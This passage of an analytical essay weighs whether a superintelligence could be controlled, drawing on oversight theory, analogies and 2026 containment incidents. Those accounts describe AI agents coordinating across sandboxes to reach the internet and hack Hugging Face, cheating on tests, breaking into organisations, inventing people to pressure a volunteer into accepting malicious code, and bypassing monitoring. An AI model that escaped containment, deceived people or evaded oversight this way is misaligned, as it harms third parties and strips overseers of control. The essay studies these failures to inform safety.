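Commenters on their essay reply that a system doesn't have to predict something to control it. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path through many bounces, but keeps it in parts of the table where the flippers can reach it. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they build roofs that work in any weather. A superintelligence could choose plans that don't depend on details it can't foresee.

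This reply seems right, but steering a chaotic system requires repeated corrections. One commenter suggests that if a system could influence a person only through continual contact, a retreat in the countryside might clear that person's mind. Overseers would then have a reason to interrupt contact regularly. Interruptions wouldn't stop a system that needed only one successful conversation, and chaos would also limit how well the overseers could predict the consequences of the system's actions.

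### What overseers can do to an AI system

Human overseers also have powers over software that no jailer has over a prisoner. *AI Is Easy to Control*, by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, emphasises these powers and puts the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic, though he welcomes the essay as a serious contribution.

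One of these powers is access to the system's internals. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas an employer can't do this to an employee's brain. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having these numbers is very far from understanding them. It agrees that having them is a reason for hope, but says that research into what they mean is progressing too slowly.

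Pope and Belrose's main point doesn't require anyone to understand the numbers inside a model, since a training algorithm can adjust billions of them automatically to make a behaviour more or less likely. But this shapes what the system is disposed to do, so it belongs mostly to alignment. An overseer relying on constraint would want to use the model's internals to detect a dangerous plan and stop it, which requires a person or a reliable tool to interpret them.

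Unlike the Lilliputians, developers can also run repeated trials. They can restore a system to the same state, change one thing and see whether its behaviour changes. This seems to give overseers an advantage, especially for catching failures common enough to show up in tests.

Testing gives weaker protection against a system that keeps learning afterwards, because the system people use is no longer quite the one they tested. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Developers can learn from a small failure and try again, but not if the first serious failure is fatal.

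Control of training is perhaps the greatest advantage, because developers decide what the system learns from and which behaviour to reward. Parents and schools have no comparable control. But many goals could lead a clever system to behave well during training, including goals that make good behaviour useful only until training ends. As with adjusting the internals, success would mean that the system had the right goals, and constraint would then be less necessary.

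A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that developers have several of these advantages but objects that the argument seems to assume systems not much smarter than people. In the oversight games, the advantages would give the Guard a head start, and we need to know whether it lasts as the Houdini improves. Developers can restore a saved copy however clever it is, but tests probably become less useful as systems get cleverer, because a cleverer system is more likely to recognise a test.

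Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AI systems to help control the next, which is a form of nested oversight. Calculations by Engels and colleagues suggest this could work across a large total capability gap, but only if overseers keep an advantage at each step.

### When the gap grows

AI systems have improved quickly, and it is natural to conclude that overseers must lose control if their own methods improve more slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine this inference using what they call the capability-control gap:

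G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI stands for AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI rises faster than C_control, G increases.

A growing gap doesn't mean that anyone has lost control. Suppose, on an imaginary scale, that C_AI is 20 and C_control is 80, so the gap G is −60. If C_AI rises to 40 and C_control rises only to 85, G increases to −45, but the safeguards still have a large margin. Conversely, a system whose gap stays at +10 for years may never have been under adequate control. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the direction of change from whether the safeguards are good enough.

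Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that there is no common scale for the two quantities. Converting both to scores between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because 0.7 on a coding test and 0.7 on a security audit don't measure the same thing. An overall score can also hide a fatal weakness. If a laboratory greatly improved its network security but didn't prepare the gatekeeper to resist persuasion, its average control score would rise even though the AI could still escape by persuading the gatekeeper. They recommend assessing each kind of failure separately.

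Elo scores provide a common scale for one task at a time. Suppose a Guard is 800 points better at a task than the system it oversees, and the system closes the gap by 100 points a year. The Guard's chance of failing in a single contest starts at about 1%, then rises to 9% after four years and 50% after eight. Until then the Guard is more likely to win than lose, but it may become unacceptably unreliable long before the system catches up. Overseers who measured the trend could use those years to improve the Guard, or could refuse to deploy a stronger system until they had.

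## Does control survive if the system is far faster and harder to understand?

In the oversight games, the stronger player is trying to get past the weaker one. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that people could lose control of a superintelligence even if it weren't trying to get past them. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, he argues, would think so much faster and more deeply than people that controlling it would be "either impossible or meaningless". Elsewhere in the paper, he treats control as a contest and also attributes its loss to competition between developers, which pushes them to hand over decisions.

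### The slow chief executive

Aguirre compares a human overseeing a superintelligence to a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth the speed of her own fast-growing company. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the company, and one of her weeks is about a year of the company's time.

In Clark's retelling, the employees mean well, but they can't keep waiting for her, so they find ways to work around her until the company more or less runs itself. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

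Suppose the company's planners want to replace an old factory with a new one abroad, and a rule says that the executive must approve. She reads their report, asks some questions, sleeps on it and says no:

| Event | Her clock | Company's clock | Property of control she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report arrives | Monday, 9:00 | Day 0 | Comprehensibility |
| The landowner's offer is about to expire, so managers sign the lease under an exception for emergencies | Monday, 23:24 | Day 30 | Behavioural boundaries |
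| She refuses permission and tells the company to stop expanding abroad | Tuesday, 9:00 | Day 50 | Decision override and goal modification |
| The new factory opens | The next Monday, 9:00 | Day 350 | Emergency shutdown, in practice |

She loses comprehensibility first because she can read only a summary. Reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, she gets through 120,000 words. In the same day, 1,000 employees who each write 500 words per working day could complete up to 50 working days and produce 25 million words. She can read less than half of one percent of that, compared with about a quarter if she lived at the company's speed. Ordinary companies have this problem too. MIT Sloan describes how information travels up the chain of command as summaries and slides, and how the market has moved by the time a decision comes back down.

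By the time she refuses, the managers have sold the old factory and hired builders. Obeying her would leave the company with nowhere to make its products, so they keep building while they ask her to reconsider. Her instruction about expansion doesn't work much better. The managers have to decide what it means for dozens of plans she has never seen, and months of company time will pass before she learns what they decided.

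She can still close the company, but she may not be willing to if hospitals now depend on the new factory. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

The managers loyally pursued the company's aims as they understood them on day 30, but her aims changed later. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about accountability for advanced AI, describes a similar problem with AI agents that carry out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. It argues that control "is not taken; it is given away", which fits the factory.

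### Sensing, deciding and intervening

The account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the delay does so much damage. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals wouldn't come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. Control needs a working control loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A driver repeats this loop many times a minute by watching the road, judging the car's position and turning the wheel.

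A control loop works only if it is fast enough for the problem it is meant to correct. The executive took 50 days of company time to complete one loop. A fraud that emptied the company's accounts in a week would be over in less than three and a half hours of her time. But a decline in quality over five years would last five weeks for her, and she could probably notice and reverse it. A late correction can also make things worse. If she hears about a staff shortage and orders the company to hire 200 people, the managers may have hired 200 already, and her order would leave the company overstaffed.

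Control also needs what the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means that a controller must have at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. If five kinds of fault each require a different repair and an engineer knows only three repairs, at least two kinds of fault will go uncorrected. Chin and colleagues count how often a controller can intervene as part of its variety, so the slow executive has too little variety even if she knows what to do about every problem.

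No controller has enough variety to handle every disturbance. A thermostat can deal with a cold night but not a burst pipe, and we still say that it controls the temperature. Control is therefore always relative to particular goals. Chin and colleagues add that it also depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. The executive no longer controls where the company builds factories, but she may still control whether it makes weapons.

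The variety of responses a controller needs also depends on how demanding the goal is. Keeping a company profitable might take thousands of different responses, while stopping the lorry is enough to keep the company from shipping anything to a certain country. Similarly, a power switch has only one response, but that is enough for any disturbance if the goal is only to stop the machine. This is a good reason to think constraint could survive a large difference in speed better than detailed management would.

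Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. By this standard, the executive could be in control if the company reliably did what she wanted, even if she understood little of it. But if people cannot correct the systems that grow their food, they depend on those systems being aligned to keep the supply reliable. People can also lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court could lose control of its work because people had swamped it with fake evidence made by AI.

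### What ants could ask for

The executive at least knows what she wants from the company. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that people would know what to ask of a superintelligence, because its best options might be ones they couldn't imagine. He can't give a direct example of an option that no human could imagine, so he writes seven short memoirs by people who serve ants. He assumes that the people do as they are told:

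| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, with no study of the world | A disease kills many ants, and the humans have no idea why |
| Anything, with satisfaction as the reward for killing anteaters near a colony | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
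| Give information only | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways the ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill and its surroundings as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who can never leave Earth |
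| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans guesses, and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

The anteater farms are the clearest problem for anyone writing rules, because the ants had no concept of a farm and so couldn't have forbidden one. Nobody could explain the mistake to them afterwards either. A list of permitted actions avoids this difficulty, since the ants need to describe only things they already understand. The rules that let humans give only information, or act only in ways ants recognise, work this way. But under these rules, the ants die of a disease that the humans could have treated. The rules may also be unsafe. Conitzer suggests that humans allowed only to redirect ants might lead them towards anteaters to enjoy rescuing them.

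The way out that the last memoir seems to offer leaves the ants with little control. The humans have to decide what an ant would think about relativity, but an ant that could have an opinion on relativity would be a very different creature. The council's conclusions would therefore come mostly from the humans' own ideas about what is good for ants.

Unlike ants, people can state general limits without knowing the details. A patient who couldn't follow an operation can still tell the surgeon not to risk blinding her. This works because they mean the same thing by blindness and she can tell later whether it has happened. Limits on deaths or on oxygen levels in the air might work similarly. A limit on "manipulation" or "loss of autonomy" would be harder to apply to methods that nobody had imagined.

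Conitzer also allows that the gap might be much smaller than the one between people and ants. A superintelligence might understand each subject about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, and people could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds it hard to be confident of this, and points out that quantum physics still defies intuition after a century. However, engineers use quantum physics to build reliable electronics, so people can sometimes control things they find hard to picture.

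*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that AI systems needn't be incomprehensible. If a system stored its knowledge in an organised form that people could read and edit, they could change its behaviour directly instead of only influencing it through training. This would help people understand individual ideas, but it wouldn't solve the executive's reading problem, because she can't read her employees' 25 million words even though they are all in plain English.

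### How slow principals govern fast agents

Real executives rarely approve every decision, even at normal speed. Ribbonfarm's *CEOs Don't Steer* (2017) argues that a good chief executive mainly keeps the company going in one direction while other people make the local decisions. The blogger apenwarr reports a management book's claim that executives can't enforce a strategy, because employees follow the company's values first. But an executive can send back a decision that conflicts with those values. On this view, the slow executive went wrong by reserving a decision about a factory for herself.

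She could set limits in advance instead. She could cap what the company may spend in a month and have the bank refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. She could also arrange automatic stops, which work no matter how slowly people react. Stock exchanges use them because trading programs act too fast for officials to intervene. When prices fall far enough, the exchange's computers pause trading and give people time to think.

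This is a strong reply to the argument from speed, but the stops can cause long delays. If the executive takes one of her days to decide whether to restart the company, it loses 50 company days. Four stops in a company year would leave it idle for 200 days. The managers would want to raise the threshold or restart without her, and a rival without automatic stops would have an advantage. Fixed limits also go out of date sooner when the company changes faster. If the executive reviews a spending cap once a month by her calendar, more than four company years pass between reviews.

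Unlike the executive, overseers of an AI system can suspend it while they sleep or run it more slowly. The executive summary of Aguirre's earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, similarly recommends using legal limits and security features in chips to cap the computation that AI systems use, partly to prevent them from operating too quickly. A difference in speed therefore needn't be permanent as long as people control the computers. But slowing the system down would sacrifice much of its value, and it wouldn't make the system's ideas any easier to understand.

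### Waiting for experiments

The story of the executive also speeds up physical processes that a fast mind couldn't. Her builders pour concrete 50 times as fast as she would expect, but a superintelligence in our world would have to wait for concrete to set at its normal speed. Sandberg (2018) notes that computers have already met the fundamental limit on the speed of communication, and that large moving parts respond slowly. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience as more than 18 hours.

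This is the main weakness of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's story in which humanity is the fast thinker. In a later video adaptation, which Yudkowsky reviewed, the stars begin to flicker in a code. The people are considerably cleverer than we are, and they work out that the flickers form an image about four million bits long. Another image arrives every ten years. After four or five images, physicists have a nearly complete theory of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions and contains the computer that simulates ours.

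The senders are slow and not very bright, and a million years of human planning lasts about three hours for them. They connect humanity to their internet, where the humans study the senders' science, send a few forged emails, and get someone to make proteins that assemble into tiny machines. Soon afterward, the humans have escaped and the senders have lost.

The EA Forum commenter who called the story a bad analogy also thought it ridiculous that the humans could watch a video of five-dimensional creatures touching a rock and work out how they reproduce, because too many explanations would fit. No one can choose between theories that make the same predictions about the available data just by thinking more. That takes more data, which in the story arrives at the senders' pace.

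Even in the story, chemistry limits how fast the humans can act. The proteins take three days to make, about 24 times as long as all the planning before them. If the senders had been suspicious, they could have noticed the order and cancelled it in that time.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to study how much intelligence can speed up discovery. A researcher repeatedly picks an idea and tests it. The share of ideas worth testing is r, and β is the chance that the researcher is clever enough to go straight to the best one. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. The chance that a test is useful is:

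P = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in ten is good. An ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 picks a good idea 19% of the time, and a superintelligence with β = 0.9 picks one 91% of the time. If each test takes a week and a project needs 50 discoveries, the ordinary researcher will take about 263 weeks and the superintelligence about 55. Nobody can finish in fewer than 50 weeks, however intelligent. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

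The model probably understates what a superintelligence could do. In the formula, its advantage over the ordinary researcher can't exceed nine times (0.9 divided by 0.1), but that limit comes from the values chosen for β. The model also assumes everyone runs the same tests, one at a time. A real superintelligence might run a thousand experiments in parallel, design one that settled several questions at once, or find a way to avoid a slow test. Still, if a test can't be avoided, the minimum time it takes is the same for a superintelligence as for anyone else.

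Luuk also finds that compulsory approvals slow down the cleverest researchers most, because they waste little time otherwise. Suppose a person needs 100 days of experiments for a project and a superintelligence needs 10. If both must also wait 10 days for approval, they take 110 and 20 days, and the superintelligence's advantage falls from 10 times to 5.5 times. In the simulations with fast digital tests, requiring approval for some of the steps cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

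Approval gives people time, but it improves the decision only if they can understand what they are approving. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker for purely digital work, such as writing software to break into other computers, where a system can try something and see the result almost immediately. He therefore recommends designs that "put physics in the loop", so that important actions can't happen at the speed of software.

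### Handing oversight to faster systems

When a limit must respond faster than a person can, something else has to apply it. Sienicki and Sienicki think that restricted permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can provide much of the control, and that people needn't approve every action for control to be effective. They add that these measures help only if they still let people restrain the system when conditions change.

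Speed alone doesn't make an automatic overseer hard to trust. A fuse acts faster than any electrician and has no goals. A program that blocks payments above a limit is nearly as simple, and a person can read all of it in an afternoon. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from loss of control through inferiority* similarly points out that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many decisions for them, but it doesn't generally seem to disempower them.

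Simple programs can check only simple things, though. A spending limit won't help the executive judge whether a 3,000-page plan is honest. She could hire a deputy who works at the company's speed, reads everything and reports to her, but then she has to know that the deputy is loyal and understands what she cares about. Using one AI system to watch another raises the same question, and nested oversight raises it again at every step.

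People could also lose control gradually by delegating this way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote in 2014 that if machines did nearly all productive work, including management, people would find it harder and harder to control events directly. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that people would probably have to leave the management of powerful new technologies to AI systems, which he calls "a very problematic delegation of control".

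*Control Inversion* allows that people might in theory build a controlled superintelligence from formally verified systems, if they took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. The industry would have to reverse its current priorities almost completely. This concession is significant because it means the difference in speed doesn't make control impossible in principle. People could study each new system for as long as they needed before building the next. But they would still have to write the specification themselves, and like Conitzer's ants, they could include only the dangers they were able to describe.

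## What have the containment failures of 2026 shown?

The arguments so far concern a system that nobody has built, but in 2026 existing AI systems provided some direct evidence about containment when they reached real organisations' computers during tests and training. They were agents, which could pursue a task over many steps by running code and using other software. None was a superintelligence, and in most cases they were only trying to pass a test of hacking skills.

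### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the test in an environment that its first disclosure, on July 21, described as "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 2026). The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. The agents communicated anyway, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold solutions to the test.

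According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and an agent reached the internet on May 26. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the messages. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, and on July 8 the agents regained internet access and started exchanging messages again. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part over the following days.

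Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, which it announced on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

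OpenAI had software to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. It also locked away the main model involved and paused some of its training.

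### Two tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment had left the connection open.

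The earliest case dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until the review in late July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and contacted the organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training.

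The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left the connection open to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, but the volunteer refused.

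This activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The team stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour.

Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 attempts. That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately.

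### September's slow shutdown

By late August, OpenAI had a new rule for its most severe alerts. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they had to pause the activity that triggered it. The company was also working towards fully automatic shutdowns.

On September 20, an agent in training got around a block on live internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

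OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, rested on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this, but the agent still had hours to continue.

OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training was already penalising this behaviour correctly.

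### Was there a barrier to defeat?

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a superintelligence that takes control from humanity. In their tree, containment of a superintelligence fails if its developers never used any, or if the system escapes whatever they used. Either is enough. The 2026 systems were much weaker, but the same distinction is useful for sorting the incidents:

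| Incident | Intended boundary | How long it went unnoticed | Who noticed | What happened to the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No internet, no contact between separate tasks | 54 days before OpenAI's alert, though one team saw signs early | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Agents defeated it |
| Anthropic's three cases | No internet | From April to late July | Anthropic, in old records | It was never there |
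| AISI's test | Only the scope of the task | About three days | AISI's security team | AISI had chosen not to have one |
| OpenAI's September run | No live internet | About 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring | An agent found a gap in it |

The first case is the clearest defeat of containment, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, though even there the monitoring was missing. The September case is less clear, because better configuration would have closed the gap. AISI stresses that its agents did not escape the sandbox protecting its own systems, but they never tried to. As with Gulliver's chains, we don't know whether that sandbox would have held.

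Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might use no containment because they are unable to, think it wouldn't work, or want the system to take over. None of these reasons explains the cases here. Anthropic thought it had a barrier, and AISI thought its test would be more informative without one.

The two branches of the tree call for different remedies. Let u be the chance that no working barrier is in place, and e the chance that a system gets past a barrier that is. The total chance of failure is:

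P = u + (1 − u) × e

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so the figures here are invented. If u is 20% and e is 5%, then P is 24%. A perfect barrier, with e at zero, would reduce P only to 20%, while halving u would reduce it to 14.5%. With a system this easy to contain, developers would do better to check that their barriers exist than to perfect them.

But if a superintelligence could get past almost anything, so that e was 90%, then P would be 92%, and halving u would only reduce P to 91%. People who think a superintelligence would certainly escape are making a claim about e, but Anthropic's and AISI's cases are evidence about u. The cases give good reason to doubt that developers would apply containment reliably, but little evidence of how well a properly applied barrier would work.

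### The price of isolation

Developers have strong reasons to leave openings in their containment. Even the isolated sandboxes OpenAI used in July had a limited opening so that the models could install the software they needed. Customers want agents that can search the web, answer email or repair code on a company's servers, and an agent that can do none of these is much less useful to them. A developer that isolates its systems more strictly than its rivals may also fall behind in research. OpenAI said in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant costs and delays.

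Profit can't be the whole explanation, because AISI opened the connection even though it has nothing to sell. Testers also want realistic results. All three organisations switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities, which is reasonable if the surrounding barrier holds. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test.

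An opening in a model's containment can also become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Failures do give developers some commercial reason to strengthen containment. OpenAI lost research time to its pauses, and a company known for break-ins may lose customers. But part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, the organisations that Claude broke into and the volunteers whom AISI's agents tried to deceive. A developer that doesn't pay for such damage will spend too little on preventing it, so the law should make developers pay.

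Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards could require projects to use containment. Such a board would need to inspect the barrier rather than rely on the developer's description of it. If asked, Anthropic would presumably have said, wrongly but in good faith, that its tests had no internet access.

### Would a stronger system get out?

A pessimist can argue that if systems weaker than a superintelligence already cross their boundaries, stronger ones will do so more easily. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for this. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in systems run by professional security teams. They regained internet access the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service that had given it to them.

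They also did this for a purpose that nobody would have thought worth guarding against. Most already had the test answers by cheating, but wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject those answers, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair description if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the system had developed malicious goals. A boundary therefore also has to hold against systems that do not have escape as a goal.

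OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, and much of their success came from pooling their discoveries. Many thought experiments about containment involve only one AI. A developer who tests one agent alone may conclude that a sandbox is secure when a thousand agents could get out of it together.

An optimist can reply that these were failures of configuration and haste, that people caught the systems and stopped them, and that security has always improved this way. Anthropic's cases fit this view well, since the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the company calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had plenty of warning. In the spring, OpenAI took weeks to notice an agent on the internet, but by September it took about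 15 minutes.

The claim that people caught the systems is weaker than it sounds, because nobody in the July cases caught the agents by watching the test as it ran. Hugging Face was defending its own computers, Anthropic was reading old records, and AISI's alert came from general security monitoring. We also know only about incidents that somebody found. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

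Some of the restraint came from the agents themselves. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and some took steps to stop others from copying private data. The newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it identified its target as real, while the oldest carried on. If newer models do behave better, as Anthropic cautiously suggests, that is encouraging for alignment, but it doesn't make containment any stronger.

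The optimist's remedies also depend on systems that don't hide much. OpenAI's agents described their actions in words that a monitor could read, but a superintelligence might not. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Researchers from both organisations also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

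Misconfiguration explains many of these failures, but that is only partly reassuring. People would also configure the box for a superintelligence, and the superintelligence would need only one of their mistakes to escape. Still, the four cases don't show that a carefully built and closely watched box must fail, because each involved an open connection, missing monitoring or a shutdown that didn't work.

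### When a failure might be the last

Engineers learn from a failure if they survive it, notice it and find its cause, and if the next failure is similar enough for the lesson to apply. The 2026 incidents were easily survivable because people could still switch the agents off.

Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of a serious containment failure this year, and better security halves that chance every year afterwards. This is excellent improvement, and a developer that can recover from its failures will end up with very good containment. But if the first serious failure is irreversible, the chance that it ever happens is about 35%, and more than half of that risk comes in the first year, before anyone has learned much.

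Developers can therefore still learn from failures, but only if the failures happen while systems are too weak to do permanent damage and developers act on them before building stronger systems. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Finding the cause is harder than closing the gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13, although the agents had begun exchanging messages in May. OpenAI found that similar behaviour had become more common during training, which had sometimes rewarded it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says outsiders would need to run the models, read complete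 records, interview staff and search the training data to investigate such causes thoroughly.

Developers can also cause failures on purpose, under conditions they control. During its autumn pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the September incident. OpenAI also says it has patched all the flaws from the METR and Redwood review that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this by late October.

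Testing containment this way is much better than waiting to learn from an attack on another company, but the test reveals only the flaws that the attacker is able to find. A developer preparing a box for a superintelligence would have to test the box with weaker systems, or let the superintelligence try to get out and trust it to report every flaw it found.

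## Can laws, markets and divided power bind a superintelligence?

People mostly restrain one another without physical confinement. In most democracies, the army takes orders from the government even though it could overthrow it. A customer with a good case can sue a large company and win, even though the company almost always has more money and lawyers. Optimists about institutional constraint hope that similar arrangements would work on a superintelligence.

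### Companies as a precedent

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace takes a standard argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and rewrites it about corporations:

1. Any given corporation is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Its goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity wants. One that only maximises revenue might do well for a while before it harms society.
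3. A set of corporations with bad goals could take control of the future from humans.

Corporations cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace thinks the argument about AI proves too much. She considers the reply that corporations are made up of humans, or aren't smart or coherent enough to destroy the world, and answers that, if so, the argument needs to mention these differences.

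That is a fair criticism of the argument as she states it, but the missing premises are easy to supply. A corporation can make decisions only as fast as its people can confer. Its employees want different things, and a plan to seize power would need many of them to cooperate when any one could refuse or call a journalist. They also need the same air as everyone else. A superintelligence might have none of these limits. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that her objections either have already been answered or disappear if the argument is changed slightly, and this seems right for the comparison with corporations.

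*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations, since the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. This makes the precedent less comforting, because governments have killed millions of their own subjects. It also suggests that companies usually obey the law because governments are stronger than they are, whereas a superintelligence might be stronger than every government.

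Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power by itself. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably sell its work like everyone else, and its owners would keep the money. This is a good reason to doubt that the first such system would take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence would. Grace thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

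### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it like a separate species. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they look for safety in institutions, incentives and the design of regulation, and deny that a more capable system is automatically more powerful. For example, a system that could plan a perfect bank fraud would have no power over the bank until it got access to an account.

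According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. But this forecast excludes superintelligence, which the paper considers incoherent as people usually describe it. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could exist therefore can't rely on the forecast to show that institutions would control it.

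Luuk, whose model of discovery showed how slow experiments limit even a very clever researcher, expresses a similar idea in a formula:

Impact = IKC + KC + C

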